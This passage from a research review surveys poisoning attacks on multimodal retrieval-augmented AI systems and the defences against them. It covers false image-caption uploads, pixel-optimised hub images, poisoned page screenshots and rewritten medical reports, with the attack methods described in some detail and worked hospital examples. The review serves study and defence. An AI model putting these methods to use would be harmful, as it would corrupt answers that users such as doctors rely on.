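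Park and colleagues point out that graph systems store summaries in ordinary files and scores in unprotected caches, without a separate integrity check. They propose recording which entities each summary came from and checking the summary against them when a user asks a question, but they haven't tested this. They also argue that tampering is hard to verify because a summary of many sources has no single correct version. A digital signature made right after indexing would avoid this difficulty, because it would show whether a file had changed without establishing whether its contents were true. It would not detect false information that the system had already indexed.

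Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose giving every entity a signed record that links the entity's current state to the event that created or changed it. This is also untested, though AURA, the theft protection by Wang and colleagues, shows that a system can check an encrypted flag on every retrieved entity and relation. The signature would have to cover the entity's properties as well, because an attacker could change them and leave in place a flag that only marks the entity as real.

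For shared memories, Luo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, recording who wrote each relation, checking whether that person was authorized to write it, and resolving conflicts before other users see them. For example, a hospital could accept statements about a patient's drugs only from doctors and the pharmacy. Basing authority on a user's past reliability would be riskier because, as *SuperLocalMemory* warns, an attacker can behave normally for a long time before planting the first false memory.

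## Experiments that poison databases of image-text pairs

Anyone who can upload a captioned picture to a multimodal RAG system can try to influence its later answers, without write access to an index or graph. The retriever has to select the false entry, and the model then has to give the answer the attacker wants. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, write these requirements as two formulas. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who extracted hidden graphs.)

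Retrieval condition: sim(f(Q), f(P)) > sim(f(Q), f(Dᵢ)) for every genuine entry Dᵢ

Generation condition: VLM(Q, P) = A

Q is the user's query, P is the false entry, f is the encoder, and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. VLM(Q, P) is the answer a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, produces when P is the only entry it is given. A is the attacker's chosen answer.

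Liu and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but real systems differ from the formulas. A false entry only has to rank among the top k, not above every genuine entry. The model also usually receives several entries at once, so a false entry that misleads it when retrieved alone may fail alongside a genuine one.

### A false scan among the top results

In the toy example of a hospital database, a doctor submits a new chest X-ray with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and asks which disease the most similar patients had. The system compares images and retrieves the two most similar scans. Suppose scans A and C both have sarcoidosis in their captions, and an attacker uploads scan D with tuberculosis in its caption.

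| Entry | Embedding | Similarity to the query | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Scan D (false) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | not stored | 2 |
| Scan C | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| Scan B | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Scan D displaces scan C, but the answer may stay the same because the model now receives one caption for each disease, and the genuine caption belongs to the closer match. If the caption of scan D were just "chest X-ray", nothing in the captions would lead the model to mention tuberculosis.

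If the attacker had the doctor's own X-ray, they could do better by uploading two copies of it. Each copy would have a similarity of 1, so the two would displace both genuine scans from the results. Even then, the model might reject the captions if they contradicted the picture or the model's medical training.

An attack's overall success rate is the share of queries for which the system retrieves the false entry, multiplied by the share of those queries for which the model then gives the attacker's answer. If the system retrieves the false entry for 90 per cent of queries and the model gives the attacker's answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 45 per cent of queries.

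### Storing the user's own picture

In the Poisoned-MRAG experiments, released in March 2025, each query consists of a picture and a question. For example, a user submits a photograph of the White House and asks which building it is. The attacker wants the system to answer "Buckingham Palace". The retriever combines the picture and the question before comparing them with the stored pairs.

The simpler version of the attack stores a copy of the user's picture with a false text. The text starts with the user's question, to increase its similarity to the query, and continues with a description that supports the wrong answer. GPT-4o writes this description and revises it until GPT-4o itself gives the wrong answer after reading it. Liu and colleagues call this the dirty-label attack because the picture and text don't match, which a person reviewing uploads could notice.

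In the clean-label attack, the image and text match. The attacker uses an image generator to make a picture that fits the false description, then adjusts the picture's pixels until the retriever places the pair close to the query. This requires the retriever's parameters. Each pixel value can change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which Liu and colleagues consider hard for human reviewers to detect.

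The experiments used 50 questions for each of two databases, InfoSeek with 481,782 image-text pairs and OVEN with 335,135. Five false pairs were added for each question, and the system retrieved three pairs. Averaged over eight models, the dirty-label attack produced the attacker's answer for 98 per cent of InfoSeek questions and 94 per cent of OVEN questions. The clean-label attack did so for 90 and 86 per cent. For a single model, 98 per cent means 49 successes out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89 per cent.

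In the dirty-label attack, false pairs took all three retrieved places, so the model received no genuine evidence. Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that removed entries with identical images, which left one false pair per question alongside two genuine ones. The attack still worked on 54 per cent of InfoSeek questions and 78 per cent of OVEN questions. An attacker could easily evade this defence by changing one pixel in each copy, because it looked only for exactly identical files.

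PoisonedRAG, the attack designed for text databases, almost never worked on image-text pairs, producing the attacker's answer for none of the InfoSeek questions and 2 per cent of the OVEN questions. Liu and colleagues paired its texts with generated pictures, but these rarely resembled the user's picture closely enough to be retrieved.

They call the dirty-label version a "no-box attack" because the attacker has no access to the store, the retriever or the model. However, the attacker does need the exact picture the user will submit. An attacker could plausibly have a product photograph that many shoppers copy from the same website, but a doctor's X-ray may not exist until minutes before the query.

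### Questions without a picture

A month earlier, *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems whose users type only a question. The retriever compares the question with the stored pictures and ignores their captions. In some configurations, a second model then reranks five candidates before one or two of them reach the generator.

Ha and colleagues contrast this with PoisonedEye (Chenyang Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an attack on systems that compare a user's uploaded image with stored images. PoisonedEye also adds false image-text pairs, but according to *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its text contains instructions to the model. A filter for such instructions would be more likely to catch PoisonedEye's text than a false description.

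Ha and colleagues' local attack adds one false image-text pair to the database for each target question. For example, to target a question about what colour dress a singer wore to an event, the attacker picks a wrong colour, has a language model write a matching caption, and has an image generator draw the scene. An attacker with access to the retriever can also adjust the picture's pixels so that its embedding is closer to the question's.

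On 125 questions from the MultimodalQA benchmark, the local attack produced the attacker's answer up to 46.4 per cent of the time when the attacker had no access to the system, and up to 56.8 per cent with access to the retriever. In the configuration with the 56.8 per cent result, the system retrieved the false pair for 88.8 per cent of questions, so the model often received the pair but gave a different answer from the attacker's.

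The gap was larger on WebQA, where the generator received two pairs and could compare the false one with a genuine one. With LLaVA as the generator and no reranking, adjusting the pictures raised retrieval of the false pairs from 58.1 to 99.8 per cent, but the share of answers matching the attacker's rose only from 19.4 to 23.0 per cent. Some of these answers may not be due to the attack, since the scoring is based on key words and a model can pick the wrong colour without being attacked.

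### One picture for every question

The global attack in *MM-POISONRAG* is designed to corrupt the answers to all questions at once. The encoder, CLIP, places images and questions in separate regions of the joint embedding space. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it to move its embedding towards those of the questions. The image becomes a hub, an item close to very many queries, so the retriever ranks it above genuine images. A caption asserting that the image is relevant helps it survive reranking.

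An attacker with access only to the retriever added five of these entries. On MultimodalQA with LLaVA and no reranking, the system then retrieved the correct picture for 1.6 per cent of questions, and accuracy fell from 59.2 to 8.8 per cent. On WebQA, accuracy fell from 26.0 to 13.4 per cent.

An attacker with access to the retriever, reranker and generator needed only one poisoned entry, because they could also optimise its image to make the generator reply "sorry". On WebQA, this attack reduced accuracy to between 0.0 and 0.6 per cent when the same model did both the reranking and the answering. On MultimodalQA, accuracy remained between 1.6 and 23.2 per cent, although Ha and colleagues say that the attack reduces it to 0 per cent.

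The attack was much weaker when LLaVA did the reranking and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers. In one such test on MultimodalQA, accuracy fell only from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Ha and colleagues think differences between the two models make it harder to find a picture that works on both. The attack used the test questions to adjust the picture, so it could have less effect on questions the attacker hasn't seen.

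### False captions under genuine pictures

Ha and colleagues also tested whether a false caption was enough without a false picture. When they attached it to a blank image, the retriever never selected it. When they attached it to a copy of the genuine picture, the retriever selected it for 43.2 per cent of questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer for only 4.8 per cent. The rate was also 4.8 per cent with the blank image, so these were probably mistakes the system would have made anyway. Accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent.

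In March 2026, Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, reported a successful attack of exactly this kind. Their attack, MM-MEPA, leaves the picture unchanged and adds a false caption for each question. The system they attacked scores an entry by both its picture and its caption:

score = α × sim(question, picture) + (1 − α) × sim(question, caption)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the picture counts relative to the caption. Suppose a genuine entry and a false one share a picture whose similarity to the question is 0.3. The genuine caption's similarity is 0.6, and the attacker's is 0.9. If α is 0.5, the false entry scores 0.60 and the genuine one 0.45. If α is 1, as in Ha and colleagues' retriever, both entries score 0.3 and the attacker's caption gives no advantage.

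A language model proposes several false captions for the picture. The attacker discards those that match the picture too poorly and keeps the remaining one closest to the question. This makes the false caption hard to detect by comparing captions with pictures. Edemacu and Shokri found that the similarity scores of false and genuine captions largely overlapped.

The reported success rates range from 24.2 to 91.6 per cent, depending on the dataset, retriever and generator. The highest figure is misleading because it comes from SigLIP, a retriever that found the correct picture for only 15.2 per cent of questions before the attack. The definition of success is also unusually broad. An attack counts as successful if the model's answer appears anywhere in the false caption, even if the system never retrieved that caption. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA, the system retrieved the false caption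 for 40.4 per cent of questions, but the attack success rate was 50.0 per cent.

With CLIP and LLaVA, poisoned captions alone reduced accuracy from 59.6 to 41.3 per cent on MultimodalQA and from 38.3 to 7.9 per cent on WebQA.

The scoring formula explains why a false caption can improve retrieval in one system and not in the other, but it doesn't explain why the model relied on the caption. On MultimodalQA, the two experiments retrieved false captions paired with genuine pictures at similar rates, 43.2 and 40.4 per cent, but only Edemacu and Shokri saw accuracy fall. One possible reason is that Ha and colleagues wrote their captions for a different, false picture, so the genuine one could visibly contradict them, whereas Edemacu and Shokri selected captions that fitted the genuine picture. The experiments also used different questions, and nobody has tested both kinds of caption on the same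 system.

### A falsehood only in the picture

Some systems write their own captions or give the generator only the retrieved pictures, so an attacker's text never reaches it. Vis-Poison, released in August 2026 by Liang and colleagues (not the group behind GRAGPoison), works on these systems. The attacker edits only a detail in a genuine picture.

Suppose someone asks how many toes a rooster has, and an attacker has altered the foot in a photograph of a rooster. An automatic caption will probably mention the rooster but not its toes, so the system still retrieves the photograph for questions about roosters. The model then counts the toes in the altered photograph and gets the wrong number.

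To create a poisoned picture, a multimodal model plans the smallest edit that would make the wrong answer correct, and an image-editing model applies the edit. The multimodal model then checks whether the edited picture supports the wrong answer. The process succeeded in one attempt for 4,416 of 6,046 questions (73 per cent). From these, Liang and colleagues selected 1,260 poisoned pictures, divided equally among nine kinds of edit.

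The experiments covered two kinds of retrieval, one based on automatic captions and the other on a joint embedding. The system retrieved one picture from a store of 30,000 and passed it to one of six generators. The attack produced the intended wrong answer for 40.16 to 65.40 per cent of questions. These rates are close to the share of questions for which the poisoned picture was retrieved, multiplied by the share of poisoned pictures for which the generator gave the attacker's answer. For example, the best joint-embedding retriever found the poisoned picture for 84.1 per cent of questions in the COCO store, and Kimi-K2.6 gave the attacker's answer for 73.1 per cent of the poisoned pictures it received. The product is 61.5 per cent, and the highest measured rate for this model, store and kind of retrieval was 61.2 per cent.

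The reported rates exclude pictures the attacker failed to create. If an attacker tried only once per question, the range would be roughly 29 to 48 per cent of all intended targets. An attacker could retry after a failed edit, so the true figure would lie between this range and the reported one.

The stores also made poisoned pictures easier to retrieve than they might be in practice. They held everyday photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, whereas the questions came from WebQA and often concerned particular animals or buildings, so a poisoned picture of a rare bird would have few similar pictures to compete with. Even so, poisoned pictures were retrieved less often from larger stores. With CLIP and COCO photographs, the retrieval rate fell from 88.7 per cent in a store of 1,000 to 66.8 per cent in a store of 30,000.

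Liang and colleagues also asked each model the questions without any pictures, to find which ones it could answer from its training alone. When a model had answered correctly, the poisoned picture still changed its answer to the attacker's in 62.4 per cent of cases on average, so knowledge from training gives only limited protection.

The attack's success also depended on the type of edit. Models gave the attacker's answer for 86.9 per cent of pictures with a changed colour and 83.0 per cent of those with a replaced object, but only 58.0 per cent of those with a changed number of objects. Models can easily see a changed colour but may miscount the objects in any picture.

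### Medical images and unknown questions

The targeted attacks described so far require the attacker to know what someone will ask. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) presents M3Att, which removes this requirement by using the similarity of medical images. Chest X-rays of different patients show the same anatomy, so their embeddings form tight clusters.

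The attacker needs a sample of images like those in the store. Yang and colleagues suggest getting this sample by querying the system. The attack sorts the sample into 40 clusters and averages the embeddings of the 50 images nearest each centre. For each cluster, it then adjusts a genuine medical image until its embedding is close to the cluster's average, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels.

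This can work for a query the attacker has never seen, as long as the attacker knows roughly where chest images lie. In the toy store, the average of scan A at (0.6, 0.8) and scan C at (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.4). A false scan in that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the doctor's X-ray at (0.8, 0.6), higher than scan A's 0.96.

To satisfy the generation condition, Yang and colleagues use GPT-5 to rewrite the reports that accompany the images while keeping them medically plausible, because a model may use knowledge from its training to correct obvious medical errors. GPT-5 may change how severe a finding sounds, replace a disease with another that looks similar on the scan, or change how urgent the recommended follow-up is.

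The attack added only 40 entries, less than 1 per cent of each store, but had a smaller effect than the targeted attacks. With GPT-4o and CLIP, accuracy on true-or-false questions about the IU-XRay collection was 77.9 per cent after poisoning, compared with 89.6 per cent for the unpoisoned system, averaged over retrievers. GPT-4o without retrieval scored 67.4 per cent, so the poisoned system was still more accurate than the model alone. However, average accuracy doesn't show how serious the individual mistakes were, such as whether the system described a patient's urgent finding as minor.

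On MIMIC-CXR, accuracy fell only from 37.8 to 36.8 per cent. Both values are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing on true-or-false questions, so this test is a poor measure of the attack.

An outsider might also struggle to prepare the images. The black-box version tries small changes and measures how each affects the similarity score. Hospital users normally see answers rather than similarity scores, so the attacker would need access to the encoder or a similar one.

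### What each attacker needs

The table compares the attacks, with success rates and accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | User's query | Attacker's access or knowledge | Entries added | Store | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-MRAG, dirty-label | Picture and question | Exact query | 5 per question | 481,782 / 335,135 | 98 / 94 give the chosen answer |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | Picture and question | Exact query, retriever | 5 per question | 481,782 / 335,135 | 90 / 86 give the chosen answer |
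| MM-PoisonRAG, local | Question | Question | 1 per question | Pairs from the benchmarks | Up to 46.4 give the chosen answer |
| MM-PoisonRAG, local | Question | Question, retriever | 1 per question | Pairs from the benchmarks | Up to 56.8 give the chosen answer |
| MM-PoisonRAG, global | Question | All test questions, retriever | 5 in total | Pairs from the benchmarks | Accuracy 59.2 → 8.8 on MultimodalQA |
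| MM-MEPA | Question | Question | 1 per question | Pairs from the benchmarks | 24.2–91.6, by a broad definition |
| Vis-Poison | Question | Question | 1 per question | 30,000 | 40.2–65.4 give the chosen answer |
| M3Att | Medical image and question | Sample of similar images, encoder | 40 in total | More than 4,000 | Accuracy 89.6 → 77.9 on IU-XRay |

Poisoned-MRAG has the highest success rates against the largest databases, so size alone is not enough protection. But its attacker knows the most about the query and can supply every retrieved result. Vis-Poison has lower success rates, but its attacker uses only one picture and has no control over the text, so it is the more realistic threat to a website that accepts photographs from the public. M3Att most closely matches the case of an attacker who wants to harm a hospital but can't predict its questions.

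### Checking entries before storing them

Ha and colleagues tried to detect false pairs by looking for captions that didn't match their pictures, with a threshold that would wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine entries. This method caught none of the false pairs, because the attacks produce pictures and captions that match. A second detector, which looked for unusual text or altered pixels, flagged 10.4 per cent of entries from the local attack without access and 3.2 to 4.0 per cent of those from the global attack. The rate for the global attack is below the false-alarm rate, so the detector was no better at finding those entries than flagging at random.

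Vis-Poison was also hard to detect. A tool for finding forged images blocked 7 of 180 poisoned pictures. A text check that looked for instructions and factual errors in the pictures' automatic captions blocked 41. The same text check blocked every PoisonedEye entry, because these contained instructions. An operator who tested the check only on attacks that contain instructions would have overestimated its effectiveness.

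Image purification tries to remove hidden changes from a picture and reconstruct it. It worked better against adjusted pixels than against copied pictures, which contain no hidden changes to remove. In Liu and colleagues' test on OVEN, it lowered the clean-label attack's success rate by 66 percentage points, but the dirty-label attack's by only 4. Purification also reduced accuracy without an attack from 82 to 70 per cent, and processing the store took about 23 hours on four powerful graphics processors.

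### Changing or separating what the model sees

Liu and colleagues also tried searching with only the picture or only the question, or with each separately and then merging the results, instead of combining the two in the query. The table gives percentages for 20 InfoSeek questions, so each question accounts for 5 percentage points.

| Search method | Clean-label success | Dirty-label success | Accuracy without attack |
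|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and question combined | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Picture only | 60 | 85 | 35 |
| Question only | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| Separate searches, merged | 65 | 85 | 60 |

Every change that weakened the attacks made the system much worse for ordinary users. Searching with the question alone stopped more than half of the dirty-label attacks, but the system then answered only 3 of the 20 questions correctly when there was no attack. The separate searches reduced accuracy less, by 35 points, but stopped few dirty-label attacks.

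Retrieving more pictures is a milder change. When Liang and colleagues gave the models three pictures instead of one, Vis-Poison's average success rate fell from 70.6 to 63.1 per cent in cases where the poisoned picture ranked first. The two extra pictures came from a general photo collection and may have been unrelated to the question. A genuine picture of the same bird might have lowered the rate further.

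IRAG, a system that Ruikun Luo and colleagues presented in 2026, separates the retrieved image-text entries from each other to limit the influence of false text. This should help most when one false entry appears among several genuine ones. If the attacker supplies every retrieved entry, as in the dirty-label attack, the model still sees only false entries. Separation also can't reveal that someone has edited a picture, and it could reduce performance on clean data because some questions require the model to compare two pictures.

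### Deciding which source to trust

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, July 2026) introduced a benchmark called QIMG-7 and a method for choosing between sources. QIMG-7 contains 110 questions that need answers of several sentences. Each question has 16 versions, which combine reliable or false text with either a genuine image or one of seven kinds of misleading image, such as images with false captions, pictures of the wrong subject and edited scenes.

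The benchmark begins after retrieval, so it tests only whether the model uses the false evidence. A language model scores how well trusted sources support each answer, from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o-mini used all the text and images together, its answers averaged 0.908 with reliable text and 0.490 with false text.

The method, called source-aware trust resolution, first has the model write three answers: one from memory, one from the retrieved text and one from the text and image together. A language model then compares the answers with the evidence and judges whether the text is reliable. In the best-scoring version, Field-Selector, the system uses the answer from memory if the text seems weak, suspicious or contradictory. Otherwise, it uses whichever of the three answers the language model chose.

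Field-Selector's average score over reliable and false text was 0.816, compared with 0.699 for the system that always used everything. A simpler method that checked only the text scored 0.800. Field-Selector's lead over this method was 0.015, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.036, so it is uncertain whether considering images and candidate answers helps. The test gave the model several text passages but only one image, which made false text more influential than a false picture.

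The average can hide a loss on clean data. Eletter and colleagues note that a simple trust check, which rejects all retrieved evidence if it seems unreliable, protects well against false text but loses some of the benefit of retrieval when the evidence is sound. Suppose Field-Selector lowered the score with reliable text by 0.05, from 0.908 to 0.858. Its score with false text would then have to be 0.774 to give the same average, a gain of 0.284 over the original system. If p is the share of questions for which the system retrieves false text, the gain outweighs the loss only when

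0.284p > 0.05(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 15 per cent. On a site where false text affects one question in a hundred, the method would make the average answer slightly worse, but an operator might accept this to avoid a few very harmful answers. The system also has to write three answers and make one more model call for each question.

Field-Selector's language model reads captions but doesn't see the images, so it could detect a Vis-Poison edit only if the answer based on the image disagreed with the other answers. The model also can't rely on memory to answer questions about private records. If the hospital's system flagged the report attached to Keller's scan as unreliable, the safe response would be to tell the doctor that it can't answer.

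## Images optimised to be retrieved: hubs and poisoned page scans

The global attack in *MM-POISONRAG* turned an image into a hub for nearly all queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, had described such attacks two months earlier, in December 2024. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who extracted stored images and captions.) In *Adversarial Hubness*, the attacker makes a hub by slightly changing the pixels of any picture, such as an advertisement.

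### How small pixel changes move a vector

An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the image's similarity to a chosen target. The attacker then adjusts each pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the similarity.

Changing one pixel value has almost no effect on an image's cosine similarity, but small changes to many values can add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one level out of 255 changes the similarity by one ten-millionth. Changing all of them by 16 levels in the right direction would then raise the similarity by 150,528 × 16 / 10,000,000, or about 0.24. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting it by less than 0.001. Both altered images would look much like the original to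 a person.

The gradient is accurate only near the current picture, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a value moves beyond the permitted limit, the attacker sets it back to the limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

### Why one vector can be close to many queries

Suppose three doctors search the hospital store for "swollen lymph nodes", "wrist fracture" and "chest CT", and each embedding has four numbers. The query embeddings are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Each matching scan has 0.5 where its query has 1, and 0.87 in the fourth position, which only images use. The fourth number represents the gap that CLIP leaves between images and texts.

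The mean of the three queries is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0). An attacker who could move a picture's embedding to this point would get the following similarities:

| Query | Scan A | Scan B | Scan C | Attacker's picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen lymph nodes | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Wrist fracture | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Chest CT | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The attacker's picture ranks first for all three queries, although it matches none of them in meaning. It outranks the genuine scans because they are fairly far from their own queries.

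If 100 queries were at right angles to each other, their mean would have a similarity of only 0.1 to each, and the attack would fail, but real queries are closer together. For a large number of queries with an average similarity of r to each other, the average similarity to their mean is about √r. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.219 between texts in ImageBind, an encoder for six kinds of data including text, images and sound. The formula predicts a similarity of 0.47 to the mean, and they measured 0.454.

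Genuine images had an average similarity of 0.311 to their own captions, while the attacker's image reached 0.392 to the queries. The mean itself scored higher than the attacker's image, because small pixel changes couldn't move the image all the way to the mean.

### One image for 21,000 queries

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 photographs from COCO, with 25,000 captions as queries. They optimised each hub using 100 random captions and changed pixel values by at most 16 levels. With ImageBind, one hub ranked first for 21,136 captions. Some genuine images are natural hubs, close to many unrelated queries by chance, but the top natural hub ranked first for only 102 captions.

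The correct photograph ranked first for 48.4 per cent of captions before the attack and 10.9 per cent afterwards. It was still in the top ten for 79.8 per cent, down from 81.0 per cent. A single hub takes only one place in the results, so a RAG system that retrieves ten images would usually still receive the genuine one. Zhang and colleagues tested only retrieval, so their results don't show how often a model would use the hub in its answer.

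The attack also depends on the attacker knowing roughly what users ask. Hubs made from video captions ranked first for 35.8 per cent of the COCO captions, compared with 10.6 per cent for hubs made from descriptions of sounds and 4.8 per cent for hubs made from descriptions of birds.

Hubs were less effective when users searched with a picture. With ImageBind and a store of 200 bird photographs, a hub ranked first for 5.5 per cent of picture queries. Images are closer to other images than to texts, so the genuine matches were harder to outrank. The hub was in the top ten for 87.7 per cent of queries, but in such a small store a random picture would reach the top ten about 5 per cent of the time.

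### Hubs aimed at one subject

A hub that appears for every query is easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for captions containing a particular word and for clusters of captions with similar meanings. They tested both kinds against query-bank normalisation, a defence that other researchers developed for natural hubs.

The defence keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of images that are close to many of them:

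corrected score = exp(βs) / Σᵢ exp(βpᵢ)

Here s is the image's similarity to the user's query, pᵢ is its similarity to query i in the bank, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the hospital's bank contains the three queries above and β is 10. The attacker's picture scores e^5.8 / (3 × e^5.8), or 0.33, for "swollen lymph nodes". Scan A scores e^5 / (e^5 + 2), or 0.99, so it ranks first again.

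Now suppose the bank contains only the wrist and CT queries, and the attacker aims a picture solely at lymph nodes, with a similarity of 0.9 to that query and 0 to the others. Its denominator is 2, the same as scan A's, so the correction doesn't change their order and the attacker's picture wins. Zhang and colleagues give this mismatch between the bank and the target queries as the reason the defence fails. Their results with ImageBind show the percentage of queries for which a hub ranked first:

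| Hub | Queries | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| One word | Target | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| One word | Unrelated | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| One cluster | Target | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| One cluster | Unrelated | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Without the defence, cluster hubs are easier to notice than the percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues divided 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters, averaging 25 captions each. A hub that ranks first for 8.6 per cent of the captions outside its target cluster is therefore the top result for about 2,150 unrelated captions, far more than the number it targets. The defence removed nearly all of these unrelated results but few of the targeted ones, which would make the hub harder to notice.

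Zhang and colleagues seem to have tested the word and cluster hubs on the same captions they used to make them, which would overstate how well the attack works against new queries. In a separate test that avoids this problem, cluster hubs made from video captions ranked first for 91.1 per cent of the matching COCO captions.

Query-bank normalisation also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to recalculate similarities whenever someone adds an image. If it does this only periodically, a new hub can work until the next update. With a faster version of the defence, general hubs ranked first for only 3.3 per cent of queries, but still appeared in the top ten for 45.2 per cent.

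Another possible defence is to compress, blur or slightly distort each picture to disrupt the attacker's pixel changes. Even without an attack, this made the correct photograph rank first 14.1 per cent less often on average. When Zhang and colleagues designed the hub to withstand this processing, it still ranked first for 24.6 per cent of captions.

### Scoring a page with one vector or many

Retrievers for page images differ in how many vectors they use to represent a page. DSE (Document Screenshot Embedding) gives each page one vector and compares it with one vector for the query. ColPali, which Faysse and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces many vectors for the page and one for each token of the query.

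ColPali compares these vectors by late interaction. For every query token, it finds the most similar page vector, then adds up these best matches:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of query token i and dⱼ is vector j of page d. Suppose the query is "Keller prednisone", with "Keller" at (1, 0) and "prednisone" at (0, 1). A prescription with both words has a vector at each point and scores 1 + 1 = 2. An attacker's page whose vectors all point halfway between the two, at (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. A system that compared only the direction of each page's average vector couldn't distinguish the two pages.

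Late interaction therefore penalises a page that is moderately close to everything. It doesn't rule out a hub, though, because the attacker can aim different parts of the page at different words.

### Poisoned pages in a store of 1.2 million

In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (January 2025), Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues tested both retrievers on 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. They chose 100 pages that were especially irrelevant to the test queries and altered each in three ways. The first method changed the page's pixels directly, the second added a learned noise pattern, and the third shrank the page and changed only a border around it.

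They used about 30,000 training queries to optimise the pages and 3,610 new queries to test them. The table shows how often, in per cent, a single altered page ranked first or in the top ten.

| Method | DSE: first / top ten | ColPali: first / top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Direct changes | 11.8 / 41.9 | 10.3 / 26.4 |
| Added noise | 11.4 / 41.0 | 2.1 / 8.9 |
| Border | 10.8 / 40.0 | 2.7 / 9.9 |

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that ColPali is generally harder to attack and attribute this to its more complex scoring, but their other tests gave less consistent results. When the attacker knew the exact queries and targeted ten related ones, every altered page ranked first with both retrievers, and the attack needed smaller pixel changes for ColPali than for DSE.

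They then took a page optimised on Wikipedia queries and added it to ten other document collections. With direct changes, the page reached the top five more often with ColPali than with DSE in six of the ten. In two of the others, it reached the top five for 69.2 and 52.8 per cent of queries with DSE, compared with 20.2 and 36.6 per cent with ColPali. On a French collection, the attack almost never worked with either retriever.

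The broad attack required heavy editing, which left the pages blurred or with obvious patches of noise. Such a page could still disrupt an automated system that nobody checks. A company that wanted customers to read its page would more likely target a few known queries, which required changes that were much harder to see.

### Retrieval and answer in one image

Zhuang and colleagues tested only whether the retriever selected the page. In April 2025, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, added a second aim, to make the model give a chosen answer. Their attack minimises a combined loss, a number that falls as the image gets closer to both aims:

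L = λ_R L_R + λ_G L_G

L_R is the image's total similarity to unrelated queries minus its total similarity to the target queries. L_G is high when the model is unlikely to give the attacker's answer to the target queries or the correct answer to unrelated ones. The weights λ_R and λ_G set the balance between retrieval and generation. A pixel change can lower one loss and raise the other, so the optimised image is a compromise between the two.

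The main experiments used 100 questions and 1,000 document pages about artificial intelligence. Besides ColPali, Shereen and colleagues tested CLIP and GME, a newer encoder that gives each page one vector. They used three small open models to write the answers and repeated each targeted attack with five starting images.

The table shows the results for one target question. The last column measures how similar the model's answer was to the attacker's when the model received only the poisoned image, not how often the attack succeeded.

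| What the attacker knows or does | Poisoned page ranked first (%) | Similarity to the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows retriever and generator | CLIP 100, GME 60–80, ColPali 40–60 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Optimises for several models, including the right ones | CLIP 100, ColPali 40, GME 0 | 0.47–0.81 |
| Knows only the retriever | 76 on average | 0.45 |
| Knows only the generator | 0 | 0.85 |
| Knows neither | 0 | 0.46–0.47 |
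| Asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for an image | CLIP 100, GME 100, ColPali 60 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Asks GPT-5 for an image | CLIP 40, GME 40, ColPali 20 | About 0.6–0.9 |

Images optimised for the wrong models still scored about 0.46, probably because false and true answers to the same question share many words. A score of 0.55 may therefore mean that the attack hardly changed the answer. Each retrieval percentage for a particular system is also based on only five images, so 60 per cent means three images.

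Shereen and colleagues describe black-box attacks as ineffective in one place and successful in another. Optimised images didn't work on unknown models at all, but images generated by Gemini and GPT-5 sometimes did. They attribute these successes to readable text in the generated images, which both the retriever and the generator can use. The prompts for these images named the target system's dataset and models, so this wasn't a strict black-box test.

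They also tried to create one image that would rank first for every question and cause the model to refuse to answer. When they had full knowledge of a system using CLIP, the image ranked first for 90 to 98 per cent of new questions. With ColPali and GME, it never ranked first and reached the top five for 5 to 19 per cent of questions. On a second collection, of restaurant companies' sustainability reports, it ranked first with ColPali for 4 to 5 per cent.

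These results suggest that late interaction is only part of the reason for ColPali's resistance, because GME resists the attack without it. When Shereen and colleagues replaced ColPali's maximum with an average, the image ranked first for 25 per cent of questions. When they averaged the vectors first and compared one vector per page, it ranked first for only 5 per cent, or one of the 20 test questions. They suggest that the gap between images and texts matters more. With CLIP, an attacker can move a single picture close to all queries because the queries share one region. ColPali and GME mix queries and pages, so there is no such region to target.

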